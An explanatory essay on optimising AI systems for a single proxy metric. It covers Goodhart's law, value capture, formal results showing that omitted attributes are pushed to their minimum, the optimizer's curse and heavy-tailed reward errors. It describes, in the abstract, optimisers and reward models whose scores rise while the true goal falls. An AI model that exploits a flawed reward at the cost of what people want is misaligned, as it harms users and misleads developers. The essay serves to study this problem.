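# Over-simplified objectives in AI systems: what is lost when a machine optimises one metric

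## What does it mean to optimise an AI system for one metric?

Most AI systems work by making a single number as large, or as small, as possible. The number may be minutes watched on a video site, the share of correct diagnoses in hospital software, or the score a second program gives to each of a chatbot's answers. The technical name for it is the objective function. Optimising a system means adjusting it, usually through a long series of small automatic changes, so that this number improves. The number usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as enjoyment or health, and a system can improve the number without improving what it stands for.

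In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes wanting to be fit in a sense that he finds hard to spell out, which includes feeling good in his body, doing complex physical tasks in comfort, and shaking off the clumsiness that comes from too many hours at a laptop. Fitness in this sense is the true goal, meaning what the designer, the user or society wants from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. A wristband cannot measure this fitness, but it can count steps. The step count is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal. An hour of quiet paddling on a lake hardly changes the count, although it may do Nguyen a lot of good. The calm it brings is an omitted attribute, something that matters to the true goal but is not included in the proxy metric.

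How much the omission matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a person or machine searches for higher scores. Someone who glances at their step count on Sundays applies very little, and for them more steps probably do go with better health. Nguyen describes two holidaymakers, John and Shelley, who applied more. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. A machine applies more pressure by running more training steps or comparing more candidates before it picks one.

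### Where the number sits

A recommender system selects and orders items, such as posts or films, for each user. A model uses records of past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to click on each candidate item, buy it, or watch it to the end. A formula turns these predictions into one score per item, and the software shows the highest-scoring items in order. Suppose a site ranks by clicks, and three articles have predicted click rates of 12, 8 and 3 per cent. They will be ranked in that order even if the third is the kind of article described in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), an investigation that took months and could change how a reader understands a complex issue. Nothing in the ranking formula reflects that. Training reduces the model's prediction error, while ranking maximises the score, so a site can have very low prediction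 error and still rank by the wrong measure.

A decision system predicts an outcome for a person, and its prediction determines or guides what happens to them, often through a threshold. A clinic might refer every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 10 per cent to a specialist. Engineers train such a system on a recorded outcome, the target variable, and often judge it by its accuracy. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of an unsafe diagnostic system that reaches maximum accuracy by getting harmless lesions right and occasionally missing a cancer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. A system that calls every lesion harmless is right 980 times, so its accuracy is 98 per cent. A system with a lower threshold finds 18 of the 20 cancers but raises 50 false alarms, so it makes 52 mistakes and its accuracy is 94.8 per cent. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone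 would pick the first system, which finds no cancers, because a missed cancer and a needless referral reduce accuracy by the same amount.

Developers optimise a language model for a metric during training. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a reward model, itself trained on human judgements, gives each answer a score. For mathematics or programming, a checker can score the answers instead, by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code against tests. An algorithm then updates the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats. Unlike a recommender, which computes its score at every visit, a trained language model usually answers without computing any reward. By then, the effects of any flaw in the reward are spread across the parameters,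 so nobody can simply edit them out.

### Why builders settle on one number

Part of the reason is mathematical. Thomas and Uminsky quote a standard textbook account of training a neural network: finding parameters θ that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ). In the usual procedure each step moves the parameters a little in the direction in which the cost falls fastest:

θ_new = θ − η∇J(θ)

Here ∇J(θ) is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and η sets the size of the step. The formula works on one cost. With two, a step that lowers one will eventually raise the other. Someone then has to decide how much each matters relative to the other, which combines them into a single number. Even a single cost involves such choices. Thomas and Uminsky mention whether to give partial credit, how to weigh false alarms against misses, and whether many medium mistakes are worse than a few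 large ones.

Companies also need a single metric for experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the old version and others the new one, then keeps whichever does better, so it has to define "better" before the results come in. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) lists what companies with recommender systems commonly measure: click-through rate, purchases or completed views, revenue, the spread of sales across the catalogue, and engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. These measures can conflict; for example, click-bait headlines raise the click-through rate for a while but usually do the business little good in the long run.

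Academic researchers seldom have a live recommender system to test on, so they have settled on measuring prediction accuracy. They take a table of users' ratings, hide some of them, train a model on the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden values. A common measure is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. If the hidden ratings are 4, 5 and 2 stars and the model predicts 3.5, 4 and 3, the misses are 0.5, 1 and 1, the squares average 0.75, and the error is about 0.87. Other laboratories can repeat the test exactly, and the model with the lower error is judged better. But Jannach and Bauer point out that even a perfect prediction may be worth little to a shop if the customer would have bought the item anyway, and recommending it takes up a place where another item might have sold.

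Jannach and Bauer found 117 papers on recommender systems at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, in 2018 and 2019. Over 92 per cent relied on offline experiments alone, as did almost three in four at RecSys, the field's own conference. They call the habit "leaderboard chasing" and compare it to the error attributed to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, of relying too heavily on what was easy to measure during the Vietnam War. The count shows only what researchers measure. The earlier studies they cite, one of them from Netflix, are more telling because offline results gave little indication of how well an algorithm did in use. Jannach and Bauer do not claim that recommenders fail. Companies report increases in sales from around 1 per cent to over 500 per cent, probably depending mostly on what each company compared its system with, which in some cases was no recommender at all.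 Other researchers in the field are well aware of the problem, but when asked at conferences why they carry on, they tend to answer that user studies are difficult.

An organisation also has to get many people to work towards the same thing. Jannach and Bauer sketch how a music-streaming service might do this. The business wants subscribers to renew. A recommender's effect on renewals is hard to measure, so its purpose is defined as increasing engagement. Its task is then to suggest a mix of familiar and new songs, and its suggestions are scored for accuracy and novelty. Each layer is a proxy for the one above. The scheme is meant to keep everyone from executives to engineers aware of all the layers, because the upper ones are easy to neglect when the scores update every day.

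Numbers suit large organisations because people can understand them without knowing the context they came from. Nguyen explains this in an interview, Persuasion's *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, using an idea from Theodore Porter, a historian of quantification. A professor's written comments on an essay are rich, but a reader in another department can barely follow them, and nobody can add up 5,000 of them. Everyone roughly understands a letter grade, and grades are easy to add up, because they leave out the context. On this account, a metric is useful because it drops context, so even a cleverer metric will lose some. Nguyen still regards measurement as often essential for detecting discrimination and preventing corruption, according to Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026).

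### The standard model and Goodhart's law

Building machines around a fixed objective is much older than chatbots. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls it the standard model of AI. A machine counts as intelligent, on this model, to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine does the rest. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the objective is to maximise the expected value of

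r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A route planner has a cost and a destination instead, and finds the cheapest path. Statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility or profit, so Russell's criticism reaches well beyond AI.

The criticism is that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of specifying the objective completely and correctly. The difficulty doesn't arise in chess, where checkmate really is the goal. Russell traces the mistake to a definition of rationality that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Machines ought to pursue ours, which nobody has written down in full, so he proposes machines that remain uncertain about their objective. His argument does not depend on the example he presents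 as perhaps the clearest, which is less well supported. He says that algorithms which maximise clicks will learn to make users' clicks more predictable, but he cites a magazine article he co-wrote for this, and he says only that the effect may contribute to polarisation.

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had kept a stable relationship with it. According to Thomas and Uminsky, in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated this pattern, now called Goodhart's law, in 1975. Its popular wording comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is safer to treat the law as a tendency than to take it literally, since many targets remain usable. The tendency is stronger when the measure is further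 from the goal and when someone optimises the measure harder. Researchers have since distinguished several ways the breakdown can happen.

Thomas and Uminsky base their argument on Goodhart's law, under which problems begin when a measure becomes a target. In deep learning, the cost function is both measure and target from the start. Because AI is also unusually effective at optimising, they conclude that reliance on metrics is a basic problem for the field. They argue that every metric is only a proxy, that people game metrics, that metrics tend to emphasise the short term, and that many online metrics record behaviour in environments designed to be addictive. In their best example from machine learning, researchers looked for entries in medical records that predicted a later stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy, none of which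 makes sense as a risk factor. The records counted a stroke only if the patient had reached a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot.

Several of their other cases have no AI in them. Under a waiting-time target, English hospitals reported seeing 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but in a survey of patients only 69 per cent said they had been seen in that time. At the bank Wells Fargo, pressure to sell more products to each customer led staff to open 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Such cases show that people under pressure distort a measure, but they are weaker evidence about a machine, which has no job to protect. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* suggests that competition in a society corresponds to optimisation pressure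 in an AI system, and that the same main types of failure occur in both. The analogy is reasonable, but showing that a particular machine goes wrong still requires evidence about that machine.

### When people adopt the metric as their own value

Nguyen is concerned with how metrics affect the people who use them. By his definition, value capture happens when a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, their surroundings (often an institution) present an explicit and typically simplified version of those values, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning unmodified. Ordinary use of a proxy is not value capture, because the person still judges the proxy by the richer goal. For example, someone might aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether they feel any better and stop wearing the tracker if they don't.

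Value capture also differs from bad incentives, which can change what people do without changing what they value. After the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank law schools, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as supporting poorly served communities nearby, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the ranking. Their administrators may have kept their old values. Many applicants, however, stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and tried to enter the "best" school, as defined by the ranking. Nguyen takes both findings from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. He does not think value capture is always wrong, and notes that people often choose it for motivation, as when they buy step counters.

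His 2026 book *The Score* presents the idea to a wider public. In Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), he describes one of its central concepts, "the gap", as the slippage between what is important and what is easy for bureaucracies to track. In Science Friday's *We’re All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), he recalls a conference six or seven years earlier where machine-learning experts told him they were optimising art-making systems for good art, which they measured by hours of engagement in a Netflix database. When he objected that this was a measure of addiction, they asked him for a better large database. He did not think one would ever exist.

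This is one man's recollection, and the experts had a point, because they could not train a system on his objection. Using engagement hours as a stopgap would be controlled use of a proxy. It becomes value capture if the team starts to treat engagement hours as the definition of good art. The loss is then hard to reverse, because the system they are training contains no richer idea of art that anyone could check the metric against.

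### What can go missing

People who complain that a metric is too simple may mean any of several losses, all of which can occur with a step counter. The count omits attributes such as calm, company and strength, and would do so even if it were perfectly accurate. It can also contain errors. A wristband may register a waved arm as a step, and the harder someone searches for high counts, the more likely they are to discover this. Behaviour can become narrower, as it did for John and Shelley, who walked and missed the opera. The display hides uncertainty when it shows 9,412 with no sign that the true figure might be 9,000 or 9,900. A target of 10,000 for everybody ignores context, because it also applies to a person with a bad knee who ought to be resting. Any of these losses can occur without the others, and fixing one may not fix another. A heart-rate sensor would measure something that the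 step count omits, but the person with the bad knee would still be walking to meet the target.

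## What happens to the things the metric leaves out?

Optimising a metric can displace things the metric leaves out. A step count doesn't include music, but John and Shelley gave up the opera because their evenings were limited and they could spend that time walking instead of sitting. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described something similar in machines. He compared it to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want": when the objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

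Russell made this remark without proving it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a small mathematical model of it. With this model, one can work out when omitted attributes decline and when that decline leaves people worse off, which are different questions.

### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about:

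s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L)

The true utility function, U(s), represents the true goal mathematically by giving the overall value of a state s. It rises whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) points out that U can be as complicated as one likes, with fairness and justice included, and that nobody has to be able to write it down.

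A second function, C(s), measures the money, time, attention or screen space that a state requires. It also rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.

The designer then gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The machine changes the world little by little, passing only through possible states, until the proxy reaches its maximum. The model includes no other assumptions about the machine, so the results hold for any algorithm that reaches that maximum.

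These assumptions favor the designer. The proxy measures the attributes it includes without error, and more of each really is good. Any harm in the model therefore comes only from the attributes the proxy leaves out.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

According to Theorem 1, if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof shows that a contradiction follows if the machine has settled in a state where one omitted attribute, say well-being, is still above its lower bound.

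1. Reduce well-being by a small amount, so that it stays above the bound.
2. The proxy does not change, because well-being is not part of it.
3. The state now costs less, because C rises and falls with every attribute. Some resources are free.
4. Use them to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Since C has no sudden jumps, a small enough increase is always affordable.
5. The proxy is now higher than before. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy, and the machine cannot have settled there.

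The proof does not depend on the size of the loss. Any gain in the proxy, however small, outweighs any sacrifice of an omitted attribute, because the sacrifice does not affect the score.

The argument depends most on step 3. One referee, in the reports NeurIPS published on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), complained that the theorems rely heavily on the assumption of strict increase in every attribute, and that a casual reader could think them deeper than they are. The complaint also matters in practice. If unhappy users cancel their subscriptions and a site has to spend more to earn the same revenue, lower well-being frees no resources, and maximising revenue would keep well-being above the minimum. The theorem applies only to attributes that compete with the metric for something scarce.

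It is also not always bad for an omitted attribute to be at its minimum. Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, that share a budget of 5, so that x + y ≤ 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the machine puts the whole budget into y and ends at (0, 5), with a utility of 10. The incomplete proxy leads to the best possible result here, because a unit of budget adds twice as much utility when spent on y as when spent on x.

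### A recommender system in numbers

To show how harm can arise, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is simply the sum:

U = A + B + C + D

Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100:

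A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers settle on the sum of revenue and quality as their proxy.

The site begins with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. For illustration, let the starting state be (1, 1, 7, 7) and let no attribute fall below 0. The squares add up to exactly 100, so the site can increase revenue or quality only by giving up some diversity or well-being. One possible path looks like this:

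| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. Utility rises at first to 20, the highest value the constraint allows, and then falls below its starting value. Overoptimisation begins after the peak, where a higher proxy score goes with a worse result on the true goal.

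This is because the same trade gets steadily worse. At the start, cutting well-being from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget (49 − 36), enough to raise revenue from 1 to 3.74, so people lose 1 and gain 2.74. At (7, 7, 1, 1), cutting well-being from 1 to 0 frees only 1 unit, which raises revenue from 7 to 7.07. People lose 1 and gain 0.07, but the machine still makes the trade because the proxy goes up.

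A more high-minded metric would not have helped. If the designers had measured only diversity and well-being, the machine would have ended at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), where the site has a contented community but no revenue, and utility is again 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level every time.

The starting point matters a great deal, however. Suppose the site begins at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8. The squares add up to only 16, so most of the budget is unused. The machine still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), reducing diversity and well-being to zero, but utility rises from 8 to 14.1. People are much better off, though utility is still well short of the 20 that was possible.

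### How bad can it get?

In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of utility, however low, and any incomplete proxy, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set.

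Such a set is compact if it includes its boundary and fits inside a finite box. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually run out of resources or see utility drop below u. The condition depends only on U and C, not on the lower bounds.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason this holds. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper, three conditions are enough: each further unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last, approaching zero; each unit always uses at least some fixed amount of resources; and neither the utility added nor the resources used depends on how much there is of the other attributes. Each increase in revenue then adds less utility, but the well-being given up for it does not shrink to match.

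Neth uses a smaller example in which the effect is easy to calculate. People care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), utility is x + y, and feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the machine ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, so utility is about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to about 4.32, and utility drops to about −5.7. With a bound of −100, happiness is still about 4.32, only 0.07 higher than with a bound of 0, but utility is about −95.7.

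Losses on this scale cannot occur in the recommender example. A sum of squares works as a cost only for values of zero and above, since a well-being of −7 would have the same cost as one of 7. The example shows how people can end up somewhat worse off. They can end up arbitrarily worse off only if some attribute can get arbitrarily bad, and it is not obvious which real attributes can. A feed's diversity can get no worse than the same post shown over and over, which is a nuisance, but a community's well-being can get much worse than that.

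### Is compactness the right condition?

Neth thinks it is both too weak and too strong.

Compactness is too weak a condition because a problem can satisfy it and still turn out well. In his example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, so optimising the proxy helps a little even though compactness holds. People end up better off because beauty cannot fall below 0. If both start at 3, for a utility of 6, the same process with the same bound leaves people worse off. Compactness cannot explain the difference, because it doesn't depend on where the world starts.

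The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a floor. With a floor, the set in the definition can contain every feasible state. Without lower bounds on the attributes, that set is unbounded, since each attribute can decrease indefinitely, and so it isn't compact. Yet a proxy can do the same kind of damage even when utility has a floor. Neth passes the utility in his example through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The best state still has happiness and beauty at about 3.32 each, and the machine still ends up in a corner. He adds that there are independent reasons to reject unbounded utilities, which cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

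The objection about floors is probably more damaging than the charge of weakness. A condition for harm should not stop holding merely because someone has changed the scale on which they measure value. The charge of weakness is only a reason to read the conditions of Theorem 2 carefully, and the theorem openly includes the requirement of a low bound.

### Two conditions about balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires every possible state with the highest true utility to have at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the machine leaves all omitted attributes at their minimum, so it cannot end in any of these states. The recommender example meets the condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5).

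He defends the condition by comparing attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. Nobody represents the omitted attributes, but a good settlement would still not leave them all with nothing. The argument is plausible, but it supports only the modest conclusion that the metric falls short of the best possible world. That is not much of an objection if the metric still makes things better, as it does from (2, 2, 2, 2).

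Actual Balance is a stronger condition that compares the outcome with the starting point. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum has lower utility than the starting state. By Theorem 1, the machine ends in such a state, so people end up worse off than if nobody had switched it on. Neth illustrates this with a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may benefit from accepting slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them. But if papers with no significance would leave its research worse than it is today, however many it published, then Actual Balance holds and the policy will eventually do harm.

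In the example of happiness and beauty, the condition correctly separates the two starting points. The best possible state without beauty has a utility of 4.25. That is worse than (3, 3), where the condition holds and the proxy does harm, but better than (2, 2), where the condition fails and the proxy helps.

Actual Balance does less well with the recommender that started at (1, 1, 7, 7). With diversity at 0, the site could still reach 5.77 on each of the other three attributes, for a total utility of 17.3, which is more than the 16 it started with. The same is true for well-being, so Actual Balance does not hold. The proxy still does harm, because it lowers utility to 14.1. The condition covers one omitted attribute at a time, and this site could make up for losing either diversity or well-being but not both. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. A weaker version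 that covers all the omitted attributes together would include this case, since no possible state with both at 0 has a utility above 14.1.

Both conditions have the advantage of assuming less about true utility. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. A reader who doubts that anyone could put a number on the value of a community can still accept either condition.

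Neth also defines two measures of loss, which help designers decide whether a better metric is worth the resources it needs. The ideal loss is the gap between the best possible state and the machine's final state, which is 20 − 14.1, or 5.9, for the recommender. The designers should find out what people really want and optimise that if the resources needed are worth less than 5.9 in the same units. The actual loss is the starting value minus the final value, which is 1.9 from (1, 1, 7, 7) and −6.1, a gain, from (2, 2, 2, 2).

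How often Actual Balance holds in practice is a matter of judgement. Neth argues that the present state of affairs is usually at least somewhat balanced and that there tends to be some reason for the way things are. This seems reasonable for a community that already works well, but much less convincing for a service that wastes most of its resources, where even a crude metric could help considerably.

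### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out uncertainty, so the machine's changes have exactly the effects it calculates and each attribute has a definite value. Neth sketches a way to include uncertainty by letting each number stand for an attribute's expected value, and Theorem 1 still holds. But expected values conceal some things that people care about. For example, diversity and well-being might be either both high or both low in one gamble, while in another, one is high whenever the other is low. The expected values can be identical, but most people would want to know which gamble they were taking.

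The theorems also describe only where the machine ends up, not how long it takes to get there. On the path in the table, people are no worse off than at the start until the proxy passes 14, which is 99 per cent of its maximum, and a real system might never get that far. Other paths are much worse. A machine that cut diversity and well-being to 0 before it had put the freed resources to use would pass through (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0), where the proxy has risen from 2 to 2.2 but utility has fallen from 16 to 2.2. Someone who could tell that utility was falling might change the proxy or stop the machine in time, but how soon they would need to act depends on the path, which the model does not specify. Neth accepts that his results are about the long run, but he expects the long run to matter more for AI than for people, because developers often train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure and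 deploy them on a large scale.

The model also leaves out strategic behaviour. Publishers do not rewrite their headlines to suit the ranking, users do not leave, and no competitor offers a better feed. These reactions could make the result better or worse. Gaming would make the included attributes less reliable, while departing users would give the site a reason to protect well-being. The machine is also the only cause of change in the model. In reality, other events may lower utility and make a harmless proxy appear to be the cause. A real machine may also lack the control needed to reduce an omitted attribute to its minimum.

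Another NeurIPS referee rejected the whole set-up, arguing that AI systems do specific tasks and that engineers test each objective before they rely on it. That was a fair description of most AI in 2020, though it fits today's general-purpose agents less well. The referee also doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences, and this doubt has not gone away. NeurIPS accepted the paper anyway, partly because it turned a widely held belief into something people could examine and dispute.

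Finally, a metric can be wrong without leaving anything out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, adapt the model to proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently from the people they are meant to serve. In one example, some proxies that increase with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction still lead a restaurant agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. More generally, they prove that for any state on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy of this kind will lead there.

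The recommender example gives an idea of how large the error has to be. Suppose the designers include all four attributes but give revenue and quality twice the weight of diversity and well-being. The machine ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19, close to the best possible. With ten times the weight, it ends at about (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), with a utility of 15.5, below the starting value of 16. The break-even point is a factor of seven. In this example, a moderate error in the weights does little damage, but giving an attribute far too little weight is almost as bad as leaving it out. Cross and colleagues show only that harmful proxies exist, and say they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one.

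## What happens when the metric is only roughly right?

A metric can cover everything people care about, with the right weights, and still be slightly off each time anyone uses it. A reward model, for example, will overrate some answers and underrate others. The simplest way to write this is

M = G + e

where M is an option's score on the proxy metric, G is what the option is really worth, and e is the error. Suppose the errors average zero, so that the metric is neither too generous nor too harsh overall. Then it gives a fair estimate for an option picked at random. It does not give one for the option with the highest score, because one way to get a high score is to have a large positive error.

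### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, all still worth 0, the average disappointment is 1.54, and with 100 it is about 2.5. The disappointment grows because each added option is another chance of a large overestimate.

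If the options really do differ, searching also finds better ones. Suppose that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, like the errors. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the best of 100 scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. To find out what this winner is worth, multiply its score by the goal's share of the variance:

expected true value = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

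Here the share is one half, and the winner is worth about 1.8.

| Options compared | Winner's score, if all are worth 0 | Winner's score, if true values vary | Winner's true value, if they vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The true value in the last column keeps rising, so a longer search still helps. The choice is sound, but its estimated value is too high, and the overestimate grows as the search gets longer.

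*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the curse that assumes only that estimates are right on average, so the errors need not be normally distributed. The disappointment is the winner's score minus its value. The truly best option is worth at least as much as the winner, so the disappointment is at least the winner's score minus the best option's value. The winner also scored at least as high as the best option, so the disappointment is at least the best option's score minus its own value. That difference averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

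The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options clearly differ in value. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their original figures showed the disappointment fading too quickly as Δ grew, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. When Δ is 1, people pick the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. When Δ is 3, the average disappointment is 0.07. The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. For example, if analysts use one estimate of the oil in a field to compare several ways of developing it, an error in that estimate makes every option look better or worse without favouring any of them.

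Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the score. This pulls high scores down, usually without changing their order if all the scores are equally noisy. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others, as in an example a reader posted under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. One box of gold coins has an accurate label of 50. Nine others have labels between 36 and 60, each off from the true count by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins, fewer than the box labelled 50.

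You can tell that something is wrong without opening a box. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 67, so only around 7 per cent of the variation can come from the coins. The average label is 48.6, and moving 7 per cent of the way from there to 60 gives an estimate of about 49. That is less than 50, so the accurate box is the better choice.

Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. The boxes are an easy case because the size of the error is known. Nobody knows the size of a reward model's error on a given answer, and it may be quite different for unusual answers than for the ordinary ones engineers used to test the model.

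### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four reasons a proxy stops working under optimisation pressure, one of which is random error.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

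Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a metric reaches a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds above its design limit. Someone who learned from ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading would badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, if a teacher alters pupils' test scores to make them higher, the pupils have learned nothing more.

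Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone else with different goals exploits the metric. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, which led to more cobras than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional kind is unavoidable, since any inexact metric has it, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat. Both can be right, because people can sometimes allow for an error they cannot remove, as with the boxes. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because ordinary cases give little warning of what happens in extreme ones.

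### When a few errors are enormous

A very high score can come from a very good option or a very large error, and which is more likely depends on how rare each one is. Statisticians describe how rare extreme values are by the tails of a distribution. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability falls quickly towards the extremes. About one value in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean, but only about one in 3.5 million is more than five above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability falls more slowly, so extreme values are far more common.

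Suppose we change the table above so that one option in 1,000 has a freak error large enough to beat every ordinary score. These errors vary enormously in size and are unrelated to the options' worth. Among 100 options, there is a 90 per cent chance that none has a freak error, and the winner is worth 1.6 on average. Among 1,000, that chance falls to 37 per cent and the winner's average worth to about 0.8. Among 10,000, at least one option almost always has a freak error. The winner is then worth about 0 on average, the same as an option picked at random, so extending the search has lost all that it gained at first.

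El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove similar results for several combinations of goal and error distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When both are normal, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors have an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier than the normal distribution's, the expected goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection doesn't help. With power-law errors, the expected goal rises and then drops sharply, back to the average of all the options.

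They also give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when choosing options by the metric. If the errors have heavy tails and the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about the top half, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to roughly one option in 50 billion. The limits for heavy-tailed errors do not always apply. In an example where the goal also follows a power law, the harm began only at around one option in 4 million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the metric works better the more selective one is.

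If errors are independent of the goal, choosing options with high scores is never worse on average than choosing at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score. Selection can do harm only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst options have the heaviest error tails. Although the errors average zero at every level of the goal, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens.

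El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes will shift towards whatever it shows them. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that does best on the metric scores 61,099 but is worth only 986 when measured against the goal, while the best one available is worth 56,539. The simulation illustrates how the top-scoring candidate can be terrible even when the metric correlates well with the goal across all candidates. They warn that this is not compelling evidence about real systems. Their formula for user satisfaction also gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect match, which makes extreme values very likely.

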